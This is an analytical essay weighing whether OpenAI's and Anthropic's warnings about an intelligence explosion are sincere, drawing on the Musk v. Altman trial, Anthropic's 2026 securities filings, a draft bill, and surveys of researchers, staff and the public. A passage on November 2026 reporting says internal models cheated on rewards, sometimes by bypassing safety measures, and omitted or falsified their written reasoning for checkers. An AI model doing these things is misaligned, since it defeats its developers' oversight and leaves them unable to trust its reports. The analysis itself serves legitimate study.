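The exchange is strong evidence that Brockman and Sutskever believed AGI could give its owner enormous power, because founders of ordinary start-ups seldom worry that one of them will rule the world. It is weaker evidence about Altman, since two people who worked closely with him could not tell what he wanted. OpenAI took a matching position in public when it promised, in its Charter of April 2018, to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

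The quarrel also shows a difficulty with the guardian claim, because everyone involved could accept that careful people should build AGI first and still disagree about who those people were. The founders agreed that Google was the wrong owner for AGI, then two of them decided that Musk was too, and they were unsure about Altman.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after proposing that Tesla absorb the laboratory. That December he told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". This demand was tied to his fear of Google, because a laboratory that could not afford to compete could not keep AGI out of Google's hands.

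### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission. The case reached a jury in spring 2026, and lawyers released more documents as the trial went on. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reports that Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission and heavily influenced its early structure. PC Gamer quotes the founding papers, under which the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

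Brockman wrote his journal only for himself, but Musk's lawyers obtained it before the trial. In one entry from 2017, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry shows that he thought about money during the talks, but not that he doubted the mission. OpenAI accuses Musk of getting "cherry-picks" from the journal published and of misrepresenting his own words in the same way. Musk's filing presents him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", but in the longer passage that OpenAI published, he was discussing how to turn the non-profit into a company.

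In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors were deciding a legal dispute, so their verdict doesn't show whether the founders meant what they wrote about AGI. Altman had dismissed the case as business rivalry, saying of Musk, "He's a competitor and we're doing well" (AP, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*).

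Both sides chose exhibits to help them win, with Musk's lawyers looking for signs of greed and OpenAI looking for signs that Musk wanted control. But neither had reason to deny that someone would build AGI or that its owner would be very powerful, since each claimed to be the better guardian. The founders' assumptions in these emails are therefore more reliable evidence than the passages the lawyers disputed.

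### Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2023

No lawsuit has made Anthropic's early emails public in the same way, so most of the evidence about its founders comes from what they told investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an investor presentation with which the company hoped to raise up to $5 billion. Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months.

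The Future of Life Institute points to a phrase in the deck, "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", as evidence that Anthropic had been building towards recursive self-improvement all along. This is weak evidence, because TechCrunch connected the phrase with constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had already published. In this method, a model learns better behaviour by criticising and revising its own answers according to written principles, but it does not design a successor.

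Anthropic also predicted in the deck that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to produce a similarly permanent lead, and Anthropic used the prediction as a reason to invest soon. So far the prediction looks wrong, since several companies still have models of similar ability.

A month earlier Anthropic had told the public that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which are expensive to build. That explains why a safety-minded company would want billions of dollars, but not why it would look forward to a race that nobody else could rejoin, unless it expected to win and trusted itself with the result. However, the deck was written to persuade investors, and a company without that expectation might have used the same line.

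### The securities filing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later it published "When AI builds itself", which called for the option of a pause. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw the timing as business strategy. An article in the Miami Herald suggested checking whether the prospectus kept the language about slowing down, which is a good test.

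The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 of its roughly 300 pages as concerning risks. A company selling shares is liable for important falsehoods and omissions in such a filing, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone, so leaving out a warning can be far more expensive than adding one. Anthropic had also talked publicly about extinction for years, which made that risk hard to omit. The presence of the warnings is therefore poor evidence of sincerity, and their wording is more informative.

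Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" about existential risk. The sentence gives no probability and doesn't mention that Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the people concerned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal business. A company that raised the alarm mainly to impress investors would probably not tone it down in a document written for them.

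The filing describes self-improvement more openly as a business advantage. Mowshowitz concludes that "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In June Anthropic had put the same phrase on a public timeline, next to the date "20XX?", and written that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable. In September Amodei wrote that it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

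Anthropic emphasizes to the public that the self-improvement loop may need a pause, and to investors that the company needs the loop. Max Tegmark, who signed the November statement against Anthropic, accuses it of having one face for the public and another for investors. The accusation is too strong, because the prospectus is public and also sets out the dangers of self-improvement. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes its warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

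The warning did better on the Miami Herald's test than the offer to slow down did. Mowshowitz says Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but would do the rest of what Amodei calls pacing only if the whole industry did. This is consistent with the condition Anthropic had attached to a pause in June.

### Nearing the threshold

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to say that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) notes that this statement rests on internal estimates for future models, and that the company has not judged any current model to have met that definition. Anthropic's legal and public statements agree on how near self-improvement is. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company had announced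 "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research in May.

Another change received less attention. In a Ukrainian report comparing the wording, Syzov (2026) notes that Anthropic had warned it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. In the amended version, the company admits that this has already happened. American courts have let investors sue companies for describing something as merely possible when it had already happened, which may be why Anthropic made the change. An admission made under such pressure is stronger evidence than a voluntary one. It also reveals a problem with the policy, because a threshold can trigger precautions in time only if the company notices that it is approaching the threshold.

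Anthropic's amended filing offers an answer to the charge that the company is racing towards something it calls dangerous. Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of models safely without meaningful human supervision, and that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control. The difference between AI that does most of the research under supervision and AI that does all of it alone matters, but supervision is already difficult. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August, and the company told investors that their work could outpace the people who review it.

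### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In 2023, in the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute charged that Anthropic also removed limits on self-improvement. That charge needs qualifying, because some definition of the self-improvement threshold remained, and Anthropic cited it to investors in November.

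Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with Time, saying he did not think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company promised instead to publish regular reports on risk, to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

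Both conditions have to hold, so Anthropic has no duty to delay if a rival catches up, however large it thinks the risk is. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. A sincere believer in the guardian claim would reason as Kaplan does, but a company protecting its revenue could give the same reasons. The change took effect before the old promise had required Anthropic to pause.

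### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026, ten days before the public filing, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, model testers would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

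This is the widest gap between what Anthropic has said in public and in private. In June Amodei had called for the government to block dangerous models. A court test of whether a danger is imminent suits dangers that grow slowly and visibly. If AI can advance by a year's worth of research in a few weeks, as Chan and colleagues fear, a risk may not look imminent until it is too late to hold a hearing.

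The draft doesn't fit the usual accusation of regulatory capture, which means using regulation to hold back competitors, very well either. Fortune reported in June that critics suspected Anthropic of this and that the company rejected the charge. A company with that aim would normally want strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, but the draft's rules were loose and would have benefited all large developers. The draft looks more like ordinary lobbying for lighter duties. Anthropic could also have judged that Congress would pass nothing stronger, but only its discussions about the draft could show whether it did, and those are not public.

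### Where belief and money pull apart

| Document | Intended readers | Sincere belief | Raising money or shaping rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, May 2015 | A likely donor | Fits | Fits |
| Sutskever on takeoff, January 2016 | Co-founders | Fits well | Fits only the remark on recruiting |
| The dispute over control, 2017 | Co-founders | Fits well | Fits in part |
| Brockman's journal, 2017 | Himself | Neutral on the entry about $1 billion | Fits |
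| Anthropic's deck, 2023 | Investors | Fits | Fits well |
| Change of safety policy, February 2026 | Staff and public | Fits | Fits |
| Draft bill, October 2026 | Members of Congress | Fits poorly | Fits well |
| Securities filing, October and November 2026 | Investors and regulators | Fits | Fits |

Most of the documents fit both readings, as they would if the beliefs were sincere. Someone who thinks the leader will decide how AI turns out, and that leading costs billions, has to raise billions. A successful request for money is therefore not evidence that the belief behind it is insincere. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes an observer who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June document.

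Investors will evidently also pay for the prospect of the loop itself, with or without the warnings. The Information reports that three start-ups working on self-improving AI or on AI that designs chips raised a total of $1 billion: $650 million for Recursive Superintelligence, $300 million for Ricursive and $50 million for Inherent. A cynical company could advertise the loop without mentioning extinction, though it might then find it harder to hire researchers who worry about extinction.

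The State of AI argues for sincerity on similar grounds, saying that no company about to sell shares would arrange for its head of alignment to tell the world there is no plan. This is a good argument about the staff, who may speak without permission, but a weaker one about the leaders, who chose the milder language of the prospectus.

Better evidence comes from decisions in which a company's beliefs conflict with its financial interests. Anthropic made one in its dispute with the Pentagon, when it refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan reports that the Department of War also declared the company a national security risk, and that Anthropic was still fighting this in court in October. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up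 business for some of its principles, but those principles concern what customers do with its models.

Neither company is on record as having made a comparable decision about self-improvement. Anthropic will face one if a future model crosses the threshold it has described to investors. It will then have to either slow its own research or tell its new shareholders why it did not.

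## Interviews and surveys of researchers, staff and the public

Interviews and surveys reach far more people than emails and filings, which record the views of a few executives, and they let researchers ask people directly what they expect. The results depend heavily on who agrees to answer, especially because belief in an intelligence explosion is so unevenly spread.

### How people join

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people who fear catastrophe from AI form and sustain a community. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an invented student who joins a campus group out of an interest in ethics, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,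 takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum posts about how to make the models safer.

The research began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the community. His exchange went bankrupt soon afterwards. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors took this money to get a term off teaching, without asking what ideas lay behind it. Ahmed also said that people on the forums sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

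Ahmed and four colleagues also interviewed people who work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. On the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described most of them as "very earnest". Many wanted somewhere to discuss such ideas without being mocked, and some said they liked the community but did not share all its beliefs. The career website 80,000 Hours, which is part of that community, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to prevent a catastrophe, so its advice could lead people who feared superintelligence to work for companies building it.

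Ahmed is a severe critic of the movement and calls the urgency around AI safety "manufactured", so the remark about earnestness is more convincing than it would be from a supporter. But the remark is about people who work on alignment, and it offers little evidence about executives. The study's account of how a belief spreads also doesn't show whether the belief is true, since a true one would need forums, books and money too.

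Some members of the AI safety community share part of this criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the community had made, some named its insularity and its support for the leading AI companies. The 17 were not a random sample, so their answers don't show how common these doubts were among insiders.

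### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted the most detailed interviews about the intelligence explosion itself, published as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry, and two at non-profits.

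The interviewers asked 14 main questions about how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release models that could do such research, how the dangers compared with other risks from AI, and what governments or companies should do. By their definition, an intelligence explosion eventually continues without human help.

Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth, usually for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

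The researchers' main worry was the speed of change rather than a machine takeover. In 18 interviews they said that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse by bringing it sooner, and in 17 that society would adapt too slowly. Six feared that whoever automated research first would gain too much power. One of the six, a former company researcher, thought that whoever did so might control the future of AI permanently.

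Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas and the hard part would be telling good ones from bad. Anthropic's later tests of research judgement, in which Claude seldom improved on a researcher's good decisions, suggest this worry was sensible.

One company researcher made the checkable forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 40 hours in spring 2027. The horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months, and the researcher guessed that 40 hours was five doublings, or 20 months, away.

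The group disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response if a company crosses them. A forecaster at a non-profit said that a line precise enough to measure, such as a score on a test, no longer matches the danger it is meant to capture. Another researcher thought that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Five of the group clearly preferred reporting requirements to fixed limits.

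These counts are much better evidence of what the 25 interviewees think than of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found people through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and through contacts from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. People who dismiss the subject had little reason to spend an hour on an interview. The 20 who called the risk severe and urgent were 80% of those interviewed but only 11% of those invited.

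The answers were also sorted roughly. Field alone devised the themes, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the researchers into the categories shown in the charts. According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research models for internal or government use, but in the results only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. The interviewers did not ask whether a careful company ought to build the technology, so a researcher could give every answer Anthropic would like and still reject the guardian claim.

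### Companies and universities

The clearest division in the interviews was between company and university researchers. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would require a new idea to overcome. All seven company researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI, and some said their leaders encouraged it. A doctoral student thought most AI researchers never considered the subject.

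Both sides offered explanations for the division between companies and universities. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Company researchers also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a division even if working there changed nobody's mind. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. A professor said that people in universities take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and another academic said that anyone there who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

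Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside the universities. This freed them from academic habits, but they may also have lost some of academia's strengths. Peer review can delay a good idea for years, but it also forces people to answer critics who do not already agree with them.

Company researchers know more about the latest systems, but university researchers have less money at stake, so neither group's opinion is very good evidence by itself. Progress since the interviews supports the company researchers' view of how far steady improvement would go, since METR estimated a year later that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This progress does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself, and many company researchers were also unsure about that.

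The division may have narrowed. Most of the people who signed the September 2026 warning by Chan and colleagues work at universities, including Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. But they too chose to take part, and the list of signatures doesn't include people who declined.

The division may also be partly particular to the United States. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Researchers familiar with Germany and Britain described similar scepticism. If Chinese companies do think this way, the argument that America must hurry because China is racing towards superintelligence is weaker, but one professor's impression from 2025 is little evidence that they do.

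### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of people who publish at AI conferences avoid some of these problems, because the organisers invite everyone on a list, including people with no interest in the subject. Katja Grace and colleagues ran such surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 researchers took part in the last one. In each survey, some participants assessed an argument close to Good's: if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of them thought it had a roughly even chance or better of being broadly correct.

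An intelligence explosion was therefore not a fringe idea among AI researchers even in 2016, although few of them discussed it at work. But respondents were asked to assume that AI already does nearly all the research, so they could agree with the argument and still expect that to be a century away. The answers are also old, since the last survey took place before AI systems wrote most of the code at any leading company.

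### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 16 October 2026, compares the company's staff with American adults. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public responded.

| Belief or experience | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
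| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my present work by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| With AI, a task it suits takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The staff could have a financial reason to sound hopeful, since the company was about to sell shares. But their answer in the second row would be an awkward claim to make just to sound hopeful, because it means they expect a machine to take over most of their own job within about four years. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff seem to reason about jobs much as other people do, but start from a higher estimate of what AI will be able to do.

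None of the three rows measures belief in an intelligence explosion, because someone can expect AI to take over most of their job without having a view on returns to research.

Averages also hide differences among employees. Émile Torres told Hendrix about contacts at DeepMind who work on narrow problems and dislike its founders' grand visions. Torres still argues that the movement behind the companies wants a new species to replace humanity. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who goes to the AI industry's parties and interviews people off the record, met someone who thought superintelligent machines would deserve the future more than humans do. In the interview that Qureshi introduces, Sun says this belief is probably not common inside the companies. Nobody can check off-the-record conversations, but they may be the only way to hear opinions that would embarrass an employer.

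### The employees' doubts of November 2026

Five weeks after Anthropic published its survey, Axios reported a much darker mood. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

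The sources gave two technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. The sources said the most advanced internal models also left out some of their written reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it.

The story relies on anonymous sources and cannot show how many employees agree. Two dozen people would be about 2% of the number of staff who answered Anthropic's survey, and some of the sources worked at neither company. Alarmed people also have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. But some of the story matches what named people had already published. Pachocki had warned in September that written reasoning was becoming less reliable, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

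The companies' replies did not contradict the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. A year earlier, half of those who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer had expected companies to do this, mostly for commercial reasons. Keeping an advantage over rivals came up in 12 of the 25 interviews, and saving scarce computing power for research came up in ten. A model that customers never see can still help to build its successor, so withholding it does little to prevent an intelligence explosion and makes one harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic's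 spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The forecaster who had criticised red lines said that keeping very advanced systems internal would be a sign of fast takeoff.

The guardian claim depends on a careful developer staying careful under pressure. Mills reports that employees who understood the dangers feared their executives would put profit first, and that several thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If those fears are widespread, many of the people best placed to judge whether a developer will stay careful doubt that it will. An outside body could find out how widespread the fears are by surveying staff anonymously, and the companies could easily allow this.

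### How far the public trusts the companies

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. The most common fear in every state was losing jobs to AI, which 64% of all respondents shared. The next most common was that people would come to depend on AI to think for them, which 56% shared.

Only 15% of Americans surveyed trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to Leodex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies*. More trusted governments and international bodies, and independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. More than 70% wanted the government to help regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans. Anthropic had little reason to invent such a low figure for its own industry, though support for regulation suits its stated policy.

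These answers are a problem for any company that asks the public to let it make the decision. They do not directly test the guardian claim, because the question was about AI companies in general, and someone who distrusts all of them could still prefer a careful one to a careless one.

Other polls have had similar results. The consultancy Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for that policy, and the result might be lower if the question had also mentioned the disadvantages of a delay.

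Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 adults, surveyed in August 2024, with people who work on AI. The experts were far more positive than the public about what AI would do, but both groups wanted more control over how it is used in their lives and worried that the government would regulate it too loosely.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

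Critics of the companies often claim that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

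Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, others read about present problems such as biased systems, and others read about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about catastrophic and present dangers. If the critics were right, those who had read about catastrophe should have become less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

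The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People in every group were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

Hoes does not seem to have wanted to help people who warn of extinction. She called their fears "sci-fi doom" in her announcement of the result, which is quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The post, whose writer takes those fears seriously, argues that worrying about one danger from a technology usually makes people more willing to worry about others. The experiments do not fully support this, since concern about present harms stayed level.

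These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that frightening headlines crowd other worries out of readers' minds. However, reading a few headlines in one sitting is mild exposure compared with years of news coverage. People can also worry about several things at once, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Ahmed complained to Hendrix that policymakers who listen to speculative warnings lose time for problems with solutions they could test now. Hendrix recalled a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer asked everyone in the room to estimate the probability of doom. An experiment on headline readers cannot show what that forum would otherwise have discussed.

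### Who gives the warning

Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines said about AI, but did not test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from a company that sells AI. This omission matters for the suspicion that companies warn of an intelligence explosion to appear responsible, because that suspicion is about trust in the speaker.

A chief executive who calls his own product dangerous may be more persuasive because he seems to be speaking against his own interest. In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal could be very persuasive for this reason when he argued for giving prosecutors more power. But listeners who think the executive's warning is an advertisement would not see it as against his interest, and might trust him less.

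No published experiment seems to have tested this for AI companies, though an inexpensive one could. Researchers could show different groups the same warning about self-improving AI, attributed to Anthropic, a university professor or nobody, and show another group a neutral Anthropic announcement. They could then ask everyone how much they trust Anthropic to build such a system, and whether the government should be able to stop it. If the warning raised trust in Anthropic and lowered support for government control, the critics would have their first direct evidence. If it raised support for control, it would work against the company's freedom to act.

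In an experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy and recorded who followed the links. Stories drew about as much interest as expert information. The emails came from a non-profit rather than a company, and they dealt with ethics and economic competition rather than an intelligence explosion. Following a link also doesn't show that a legislator would vote differently.

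Until someone runs such tests, the polls are only rough evidence. When Anthropic asked Americans whom they trusted, 15% chose AI companies. AI executives had by then been warning the public of extinction for more than two years. If the warnings were meant to win public trust for the whole industry, they had had little success, though one company could still have gained from them at its rivals' expense.
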